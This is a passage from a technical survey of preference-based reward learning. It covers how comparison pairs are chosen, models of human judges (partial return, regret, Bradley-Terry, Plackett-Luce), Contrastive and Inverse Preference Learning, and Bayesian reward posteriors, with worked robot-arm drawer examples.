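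Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, derived an approximate formula for the gain when the reward is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs. The inputs are a few features of a whole trajectory, such as its average speed, so the method gives no reward to single steps. If two trajectories have equal expected rewards, the gain reduces to

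$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{c}{c + 2g}}, \qquad c = \pi \ln(2)\,\sigma^2 \approx 2.2\,\sigma^2$$

where σ sets the judge's noise and *g* is the learner's remaining variance about the difference in reward. Every such pair is a 50-50 prediction, but the gain is 0 bits when *g* is zero, 0.28 when *g* equals σ² and 0.69 when it is ten times as large.

### How much the choice of pairs matters

The choice of segments matters a good deal when labels are few and rewards are simple. In the 2019 user study, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, for simulated driving and throwing tasks or a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

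In the Gaussian process study, ten people taught a robot arm a form of mini-golf, with 15 comparisons per method. The reward model trained on informative pairs predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, compared with 62% for the same model trained on random pairs. A linear model also scored 62%, even though it was trained on informative pairs selected for it. A linear reward always peaks at an extreme speed and angle, so it cannot favour a target in the middle, and informative pairs did not make up for that. Each percentage is based on only five test questions per person.

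The most informative question may ask people to compare two strange trajectories. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) show a driving question chosen by information gain. In one trajectory the car repeatedly crashes into another car, and in the other it leaves the road and reverses. They instead drew two likely but dissimilar reward functions, computed the best trajectory for each, and asked people to compare those. People then judge behaviour that someone might want, but the researchers did not measure how this method changes the number of labels needed.

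Neural reward models need more labels, and the evidence for careful selection is more mixed. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated judges, compared several selection rules on a four-legged walking robot. Disagreement and entropy both beat random choice. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour did no better than random and took longer to compute. But Adikari and colleagues gained only a little over random choice when they picked the highest-entropy pairs from a pool ten times larger than they needed. They had gained more from using longer segments.

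All these rules can only choose among segments the robot has already produced, and early in training most of them show it flailing. PEBBLE, the main algorithm in the B-Pref tests, therefore starts by rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, before anyone labels any segments.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), short for uncertainty-balanced preference planning, continues this exploration for as long as labels are available. It trains several models each of the reward, of how the world responds, and of long-term value. The robot simulates trajectories with these models and carries out those with a high sum of predicted return and uncertainty, so it favours behaviour that might be good and for which the models' predictions still differ.

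UBP2 was tested on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, using 10-step segments and a simulated judge. The label budget ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering. Averaged over training and across tasks, UBP2's success rate was 76.1%. Two earlier methods that don't learn a model of the world reached 60.8% and 61.6%, and a version of UBP2 without any uncertainty bonus reached 62.6%. A version that kept the exploration but dropped the special rule for choosing pairs reached 69.3%, so that rule accounts for about half of UBP2's improvement over the version without any uncertainty bonus.

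The rule adds the average predicted chance that the first segment wins to the spread of the predictions. This is odd, because an uninformative pair can score as high as an informative one. In the drawer table, run A against run B would yield no information and another pair would yield 0.16 bits, but both would score 0.73. Yet the rule beat selection by disagreement alone on the harder tasks where Nabail and colleagues compared them. Perhaps pairs with a clear predicted winner usually contain a segment that the models rate highly, and accurate rewards matter most for such segments. Selection by entropy did worst, with a 0.1% success rate on opening a door.

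### Ties, mistakes and short-sighted judges

Informative pairs are often close ones, and people make more mistakes on close pairs. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and picked the one that better met a stated goal, such as running fast. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in return shrank. *CLARIFY* (2025) compromises by first favouring pairs that resemble those people could tell apart before, then taking the ones with the greatest disagreement.

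An earlier result from Lee and colleagues seems to conflict with this finding. With 2,000 questions, disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other rules but also higher returns. The two findings are compatible, because the simulated judge declared a tie whenever two returns were close and made no other errors, whereas a person who had to pick a winner would have guessed.

This is a good reason to offer a third answer. Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with an "About Equal" option, controlled by the smallest difference δ that the judge can perceive:

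$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \left(e^{2\delta} - 1\right)P(A)\,P(B)$$

With δ at 1, the judge calls two runs with equal returns a tie 46% of the time, but only 10% of the time when their returns differ by 3. A tie is therefore evidence that the returns are close. In simulations, allowing ties reduced the number of wrong answers under both selection rules.

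B-Pref's other judges each have a single fault. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a third skips any pair in which neither segment is good enough. Random and mistaken answers often made results much worse, but ties and skips did not. On the four-legged robot, ties and skips even led to better results than a perfect judge that always named a winner.

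The short-sighted judge matters most for credit assignment. It gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the total weight. If the cup falls at the start of such a segment, the fall hardly affects the label. A learner that assumes equal weights will then learn too small a penalty for the fall.

The threshold for a tie also needs to be chosen carefully. The simulated judge in *RIME* (2024) declares a tie when the total rewards of two segments differ by less than a tenth of the current policy's average over a segment of that length. The threshold therefore rises as the policy improves, so a difference that was once large enough to decide a comparison can later count as a tie.

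Simulated judges of this kind are still in use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses one that combines short-sightedness, skipped pairs and random label flips. Adikari and colleagues flipped up to 15% of labels and still got reasonable policies. They also did some labelling themselves. Each person labelled 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, and the robot learned visibly different gaits from the two sets of labels. *STAIR* also used its own researchers as labellers. People who know the method and the task probably give cleaner labels than the public would, so the error rates in these experiments may be too low.

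Careful judges can also want different things. If half prefer run A for its safety and half prefer run B for its smooth pull, the pooled labels split evenly and the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives both runs the same return. This treats a real disagreement as noise and loses both preferences. In the *LEMUR* experiments, one simulated judge wanted the running robot to go fast and the other wanted it to save energy. A single reward model trained on all the labels led to almost no progress, while a separate model for each judge worked well. The scoring somewhat favoured the separate models, because each judge's score came from the best of six policies, while the pooled method had only one policy. Training separate models also requires a record of who gave each label.

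### Models as judges, and rankings instead of pairs

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can replace the human judge and does not tire. It can also rank several images at once. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a robot arm by how far the task had progressed. They fitted rewards with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best item left:

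$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp R(\sigma_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp R(\sigma_j)}$$

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of four items has 24 possible orders, so it can carry up to 4.6 bits, while a pairwise comparison carries at most one. Alternatively, the ranking can be split into its six pairs and the Bradley-Terry model fitted to those, although the six results are not independent.

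The table gives final success rates on three Meta-World tasks, averaged over five training runs. RL-VLM-F is an earlier method that queries the model twice per pair, first for an analysis and then for a label.

| Labels | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
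| Single pairs, RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The standard errors reach about 20 percentage points, so most of these differences could be chance. Katkuri and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce with splitting rankings into pairs for each task and ranking length, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Rankings of four images used the same number of model calls as single pairs (728) and showed the model twice as many images, but brought no clear gain. When the researchers cut the number of calls to 182, with one ranking of three images per round, success on the drawer task averaged 49%, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 85%.

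The large gap to the true reward on two tasks suggests that label quality is a bigger problem than label format. The model was sensitive to the camera angle and struggled with grasping. The researchers made the robot transparent so it would not block the view. Preliminary tests with a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies.

Ranking single images also avoids most of the credit assignment problem, since each image shows one moment. This works for opening a drawer, where progress is visible in how far the drawer has opened, but it would not work for judging how smoothly the robot pulled, because no single image can show that.

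## Choosing how a preference depends on rewards

A learner can infer rewards from labels only if it assumes a rule for how rewards produce labels. The examples so far have assumed that the person adds up the rewards in each segment and tends to choose the segment with the larger sum. If people judge in some other way, the learner will infer the wrong rewards, and more labels will make it more certain of those rewards instead of correcting them.

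Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an extreme case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Occasionally it can move to a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, and from there to a goal, with a reward of 20, after which it returns to waiting. If this chance comes up once in 15 steps, the best policy earns an average reward of about 1.1 per step.

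Suppose a person compares single moves by the future reward they expect after each one, but the learner is fitted as if the person counted only the rewards in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, this learner outputs each state's value (the future reward the person expects from it) as its reward. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next, so the agent stays there and earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

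Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on learned rewards in 2018. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### Partial return and regret

Researchers call the sum of a segment's rewards its partial return, because a segment is only part of a run. The main rival to this rule is regret, which measures how far the actions in the segment fall short of the best ones available:

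$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

*V*\*(*s*) is the best return the agent can expect from state *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* there and acts optimally afterwards. Each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. This is the regret of one segment, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues add up regret over a whole learning process. The probability of preferring one segment to another is still a logistic function, but now of the difference in their regret.

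If actions have predictable results, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

So someone who judges by regret counts the rewards in the segment and also how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened.

Suppose a robot arm is six steps from a drawer handle. Reaching the handle gives a reward of 20 and ends the task. Each step towards it gives a reward of -1, because the arm has to push against a spring, and each step away gives -0.5. A person compares two clips, each two steps long.

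| | Towards the handle | Away from the handle |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
| Best return from the start of the clip | 14 | 14 |
| Best return from the end of the clip | 16 | 12 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 95% | 5% |

If the person judges by regret and the learner assumes partial return, the learner will infer that a step towards the handle earns 1.5 more reward than a step away, when it actually earns 0.5 less.

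Both rules give the same probabilities when the two segments start in the same state, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. The complete drawer runs meet these conditions.

Partial return and regret can also disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Partial return ranks a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket above a clip of someone keeping their money, but regret ranks it below, because buying the ticket was a bad decision whatever happened next. A person could also judge by the change in expected return, which gives credit for both the luck and the improved prospects. When outcomes are predictable, this is the same as judging by regret.

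### Which rule people follow

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports the main test on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 per move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers explained these rewards as dollars and let the workers drive the van. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

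Since the participants knew the rewards, the researchers could calculate what each rule predicted. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's answer, so lower is better. Guessing 50-50 scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, equivalent to giving the actual answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57% each time. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither rule predicts individual answers well.

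In a separate analysis of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more, which partial return alone cannot explain.

The regret rule also needed fewer labels. With 18 to 90 labels, rewards fitted under the regret rule produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the partial return rule. With 180 or more, both rules always produced it. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

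The game may suit the regret rule because the researchers designed it so that bad moves were easy to spot. The rule relies on people recognising good decisions, which is less likely in a task they do not understand. Every move also had a predictable result, so the results could not separate regret from change in expected return.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports later experiments that used the same game to test ways of changing the rule people used. Showing each segment's partial return or regret beside the clip moved people's answers towards the rule based on that number, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate one of the two numbers also worked, with ten people in each group.

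Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Replacing the standard question, "Which path do you prefer?", with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. Untrained people may already be close to following regret. After switching to a new game, people trained on partial return followed it less closely than untrained people followed regret.

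One experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return gave different predictions. A question meant to encourage people to judge by expected return instead moved them significantly towards regret. Each group had only ten people, so the experiment doesn't settle which rule people follow when outcomes depend on chance.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

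If people judge by something like regret, it is surprising that learners assuming partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Under both rules, the person adds up one number per step and compares the totals, so the fitting procedure is the same. When the labels follow regret, it finds optimal advantages, which in the handle example are 0 for a step towards the handle and −1.5 for a step away.

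Jia and colleagues' result implies that using these numbers as rewards does no harm if they are exact. It also makes learning easier, because the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so each reward shows whether the action was right. In simulated grid tasks, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage function than from the true rewards.

Estimation errors can cause trouble because labels on segments of equal length do not determine whether the learner has added a constant to every step's reward. If it has added 1, so that a step towards the handle earns 1 and a step away earns −0.5, the robot gains 0.5 every time it goes forward and back. It can do this forever without touching the handle. If every loop loses reward instead, the agent will finish as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going.

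Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks. They compared agents that used the estimated advantages as rewards with agents that simply took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the loop with the highest reward gained or lost reward and whether the best policy ever finished the task.

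Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding a constant does not change which action that is. For learners that still need a reward, Knox and colleagues suggest letting some segments run past the end of the task and counting each step there as 0. This moves the best advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

Values are more dangerous than advantages because the agent can collect them repeatedly. An advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent just left, so going in a circle gains nothing if the estimates are exact. The learner in the stepping-stone example attached rewards only to states, so it could not make that subtraction.

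### The case for partial return

Assuming that preferences reflect regret when they actually reflect partial return can be worse than the reverse. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes an agent in a good state, where it can stay for a tiny negative reward or move to a bad state for zero reward. Every step in the bad state gives a reward of −1. Someone who compares single steps by partial return will prefer the move. A learner that assumes regret will conclude that moving is the better decision and will send the agent to the bad state.

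So assuming partial return is often tolerable even when people judge by regret, but assuming regret can fail badly when they judge by partial return. Partial return is also much simpler to fit, because fitting a reward under the regret rule requires the optimal values for the current reward estimate, which change whenever the estimate does. The 2022 delivery-game study approximated these values from a library of policies prepared in advance and assumed that rewards were a weighted sum of known features. This is practical in a small grid but hard to extend to a robot with a camera. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still lists both rules as mainstream.

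The regret model also assumes that people have correct beliefs about the task. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot near the left edge of a grid with a treasure on the right. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right prefers the clip in which it moves left. A learning algorithm that models the walls as solid, and assumes the person knows they are, will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

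They propose a rule that separates what people want from what they believe. The person scores a segment by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n)$$

Here *V* is the person's own estimate of the future, which may be wrong, and the learner fits it together with the rewards. If *V* is zero everywhere, the rule becomes partial return, so a learner that uses this rule can handle both people who take the future into account and people who judge by partial return alone.

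In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two judges had the same goal, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same rewards from both. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 states. Comparing segments that ended in the same state reduced this number, because both segments then had the same estimated future, which cancelled out. The study did not test the rule on real people.

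### Contrastive Preference Learning

The regret rule becomes much easier to use if the learner fits a policy instead of a reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derive a way to do this from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The size of the bonus depends on a number α. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*\*/α), and dividing by exp(*V*\*/α) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is

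$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where *A*\* is the optimal advantage. The regret rule adds up advantages, so the learner can replace each one with the logarithm of a probability. Leaving out the discount factor, the chance that the person prefers segment σ⁺ to segment σ⁻ is

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\alpha\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-) - \alpha\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)\right)}$$

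The policy is the only unknown. The learner adjusts it to make the labels in the data as likely as possible, which is ordinary supervised learning.

In the drawer task with α at 1, the person's rewards correspond to a policy that reaches wide 88% of the time and slides the drawer open 73% of the time. This policy would choose the actions in run A (wide, jerk) with probability 0.88 × 0.27, or 0.24, and those in run B (straight, slide) with probability 0.12 × 0.73, or 0.09. The formula gives A a 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.09) chance of winning, or 73%, the same as before. The learner still has to do credit assignment, because it must decide whether to make the wide reach or the jerk more likely.

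Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy when given unlimited labels that follow the regret rule. The method needs no reward model, value estimates or reinforcement learning. When they trained robots from camera images, the policy had 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for a method that fitted a reward first. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which prevents the learner from adding the same constant to every action. That error kept the robot in the earlier example moving back and forth in front of the handle.

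The drawback is that the learner no longer has a reward it could reuse with a heavier drawer, because the policy combines what the person wants with how the robot and drawer behave.

When data is limited, many policies can fit the labels equally well, and some strongly favour actions that never appear in the data. To counter this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum of log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising both segments' sums by 1 would otherwise leave the prediction unchanged, but with λ at 0.5 and α at 1 it increases the preferred segment's lead by 0.5, so training favours actions that appear in the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) instead scores each action by how much more likely it is under the policy than under a reference policy.

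The method also needs the person's discount factor and, for long segments, a lot of memory. In the main experiments, Hejna and colleagues computed the labels from an expert policy's advantages, so the labels followed the rule the method assumes. Results with human labels were mixed. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the worst dataset followed a fixed set of rules that did not match regret.

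*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that the optimal advantage is not quite the same as negative regret, because it assumes that the agent acts perfectly after the current step. The paper's definition of regret, and therefore its method, depends on the policy that produced each segment. If a robot steps towards the handle but usually turns back halfway, that step has no regret under the optimal advantage but some under the paper's definition. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the agent's actual behaviour in its measure of regret. For one-step segments from the same state, Contrastive Preference Learning reduces to direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models.

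### Inverse Preference Learning

It is also possible to drop the reward network and keep the partial return rule. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, train a Q-function and calculate the reward from it:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the rewards can be recovered from the Q-values. At six steps from the handle, a step towards it has a Q-value of 14 and leads to a state worth 15, so its reward is −1. A step away has a Q-value of 12.5 and leads to a state worth 13, so its reward is −0.5. These are the original rewards, whereas the regret rule would give 0 and −1.5.

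The learner puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the Q-function to fit the labels. It then improves the policy, updates the state values and repeats. The labels do not determine whether a constant has been added to every reward, so the Q-values could keep growing. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalising large rewards. The method trains one fewer network than a standard learner, but it still has to estimate values as the policy changes.

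### Link functions and temperature

The learner needs a link function to turn a difference into a probability, whichever quantity people compare. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve. The probit model uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which follows if a person's impression of each segment has a normally distributed error. The linear model uses a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. For comparison, the table scales all three curves to have the same slope when the segments are equally good.

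| Lead of the better segment | Logistic: 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | Probit: Φ(0.63*x*) | Linear: ½ + *x*/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.99% | 100% |

The logistic and probit curves are hard to tell apart when two segments have similar rewards. They differ more when the gap is large, which affects how much a mistaken label can distort the learned rewards. If the person picks a segment whose reward is lower by 6, the cross-entropy is about 6 under the logistic model and 9.4 under the probit. Under the linear model it is infinite, so one such mistake rules out the correct rewards.

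Ordinary linear regression can estimate the rewards in the linear model, but the model works only if the differences in reward are small. In the drawer task, the wide reach is worth 2 more than the straight one, and the smooth pull is worth 1 more than the jerk. A logistic judge would choose the better reach 88% of the time, the better pull 73% of the time, and a run with both over a run with neither 95% of the time. A linear learner would convert these percentages to reward differences of 1.5, 0.9 and 1.8. The first two add up to 2.4 instead of 1.8, so no set of step rewards fits all three, and the learner has to spread the error over the reach and the pull.

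The temperature *T* sets how consistently the judge chooses the better segment. The learner divides the difference by *T* before applying the link function:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\left[R(B) - R(A)\right]/T\right)}$$

A trajectory with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time when the temperature *T* is 1, 88% when it is 0.5 and 62% when it is 2. Doubling both the temperature and all the rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so most learners set *T* to 1 and use larger rewards to represent a more consistent judge. The choice of *T* matters if the learner also penalises large rewards, as in Inverse Preference Learning, because the larger rewards needed to fit a consistent judge are then penalised more.

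In Contrastive Preference Learning, α has a similar effect on the policy. The advantage of sliding the drawer open is 1 higher than that of jerking it. With α at 1, the policy is about 2.7 times as likely to slide the drawer as to jerk it, and with α at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

Under partial return, the labels carry less information as *T* approaches zero and the judge stops making mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. A judge who compares outcomes without error always ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9, which makes the gamble a bad idea, or 11, which makes it a good one. If the judge sometimes erred, how often they chose winning would reveal the size of the prize.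 An error-free judge who follows regret does reveal whether the gamble is worthwhile, because they prefer the safe option when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11.

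## Fitting a Bayesian posterior over rewards

Fifty unknown rewards and a few dozen labels leave many reward functions that fit about equally well. A learner can commit to the one that fits best, or it can keep them all and give each a probability. The Bayesian approach does the latter. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards before any labels arrive. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a judge with those rewards would have given the labels:

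$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(r)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid r)$$

Here *r* is the list of all state-action rewards, *y*ᵢ is the label on pair *i*, and *D* is the full set of labels. The result is the posterior.

A posterior shows how uncertain each reward remains after fitting the labels, which a single best-fitting set of rewards does not. For example, after a thousand labels comparing run A with run B, the one sum of rewards that the labels depend on is almost certain. But if the rewards started with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the reward for each reach and each pull still has about three quarters of its original variance.

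### Dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller and colleagues designed dueling posterior sampling for settings where running the robot costs as much as asking a question, so the learner can't practise in a simulator between questions. It keeps one posterior over the dynamics (how actions change the state) and another over the rewards. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw one set of transition probabilities and one set of rewards at random from the two posteriors.
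2. Treat these as the truth and find the best policy for them by value iteration.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh draws to get a second policy.
4. Run each policy once and ask the person which trajectory is better.
5. Update the dynamics posterior with the transitions and the reward posterior with the label.

The dynamics are easy to learn because the learner sees every transition. It represents its beliefs about the transition probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which it updates by counting outcomes. If the robot has jerked the drawer eight times and jammed it on two of those attempts, and the prior counts as one earlier observation of each outcome, the estimated chance of jamming is (2 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 30%.

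Acting on a random draw from a posterior is called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. It makes the learner explore more when it is less certain. While the reward for a smooth pull is uncertain, some draws will be high, and the robot will then try one. Once both posteriors are narrow, nearly every draw leads to the same policy.

The reward update in the last step is where credit assignment happens. Novoseller and colleagues tried several models for it.

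### Linear regression on count differences

Bayesian linear regression treats the label as a noisy measurement of the difference between two returns. The label *y*ᵢ is +½ if the person prefers the second trajectory and −½ if they prefer the first. Let *x*ᵢ be the second trajectory's visit counts minus the first's. The model is

$$y_i = x_i^\top r + \text{noise}$$

The noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision. The posterior is then also Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ:

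$$\mu = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2\lambda I\right)^{-1}X^\top y, \qquad \Sigma = \sigma^2\left(X^\top X + \sigma^2\lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

The rows of *X* are the count differences, *y* lists the labels, and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose a robot can slide the drawer open, jerk it or pry it, and a person compares clips that show only the pull. In the first pair, the second clip (slide) beats the first (pry). In the second pair, the second clip (jerk) loses to the first (slide). With the actions in the order slide, jerk, pry, the count differences are (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the labels are +½ and −½. If σ² and λ are both 1, then

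$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying these gives a mean reward of 0.25 for sliding and −0.125 each for jerking and prying. The variances, on the diagonal of Σ, are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.625. Sliding has the smallest variance because it appeared in both comparisons.

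The off-diagonal entries show how the estimates are linked. The variance of the difference between sliding and jerking has fallen from 2 to 0.625, and sliding is the better action in 68% of posterior draws. The variance of the difference between jerking and prying has also fallen, from 2 to 1, even though the person never compared them, because both lost to sliding.

The variance along (1, 1, 1), the direction that adds the same constant to all three rewards, is still 1, its prior value. No number of labels on clips of equal length would reduce it.

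The variances depend on which clips the person compared and not on the answers. If the person had contradicted themselves, the means would change but the posterior would be just as narrow.

### Gaussian process regression on single trajectories

Linear regression with this prior learns nothing about one arm position from labels on a position a millimetre away, unless a trajectory visits both. A Gaussian process fixes this by giving similar state-action pairs correlated rewards. Novoseller and colleagues set the covariance between the rewards of pairs *u* and *v* with the squared exponential kernel:

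$$k(u,v) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The covariance also includes a little extra variance when *u* and *v* are the same pair. The length scale ℓ sets how far the learner generalises. Two pairs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. A length scale of zero makes all rewards independent.

Their Gaussian process regression also treats the labels differently. It splits each comparison in two, giving the winner +½ and the loser −½, and treats each number as a noisy measurement of that trajectory's own return. Let *Z* hold the visit counts of all 2*N* trajectories and *K* the covariances from the kernel. If the prior mean is zero and the noise variance is σ_ε², the posterior is

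$$\mu = KZ^\top\left(ZKZ^\top + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\right)^{-1}y, \qquad \Sigma = K - KZ^\top\left(ZKZ^\top + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\right)^{-1}ZK$$

The labels are a crude substitute for returns because a good run that loses to an excellent one gets −½, the same as a terrible run that loses to a bad one. The model also treats the two labels from a comparison as separate evidence, although both come from a single binary preference.

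In the pulling example, with a length scale of zero and both variances set to 1, this model gives sliding a mean of 0.33 and the other two actions −0.25 each. The variance along (1, 1, 1) falls to 0.44, even though the comparisons contain no information about a shared constant. Using this model amounts to assuming that winners and losers have returns on either side of zero.

### The Gaussian process preference model

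The Gaussian process preference model keeps the kernel but goes back to differences, and it models the label as a choice between two trajectories. It extends a method that Chu and Ghahramani published in 2005 for comparing single items. If each *x*ᵢ is now the winner's visit counts minus the loser's, the likelihood is

$$P(D \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} g\left(\frac{x_i^\top r}{c}\right)$$

where *g* is the link function and *c* is the temperature. The experiments use the logistic curve, which makes this the Bradley-Terry model.

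This posterior has no exact formula, so Novoseller and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable rewards by minimising

$$S(r) = \tfrac12 r^\top K^{-1} r - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log g\left(\frac{x_i^\top r}{c}\right)$$

and then fit a Gaussian to the posterior at that peak. For the logistic curve, its covariance is

$$\hat\Sigma = \left(K^{-1} + \frac{1}{c^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

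where *p*ᵢ is the fitted chance of the answer the person gave. The learner draws rewards from this Gaussian after multiplying the covariance by a number α, and a smaller α means less exploration.

Through the factor *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), close comparisons reduce the uncertainty more than lopsided ones, whereas linear regression treats them alike.

With a temperature of 1 and a length scale of zero, the model becomes Bayesian logistic regression. The table shows what the three models infer from the two labels on pulling. All of them start with a variance of 1 for each reward.

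| Model | Mean: slide, jerk, pry | Variance: slide, jerk, pry | Variance along (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.25, −0.125, −0.125 | 0.5, 0.625, 0.625 | 1 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.33, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.33, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.59, −0.29, −0.29 | 0.74, 0.85, 0.85 | 1 |

The means from linear and logistic regression are on different scales. In linear regression, sliding's mean is 0.375 higher than jerking's, which corresponds to an 87.5% chance of winning. In logistic regression it is 0.88 higher, but that corresponds to only a 71% chance.

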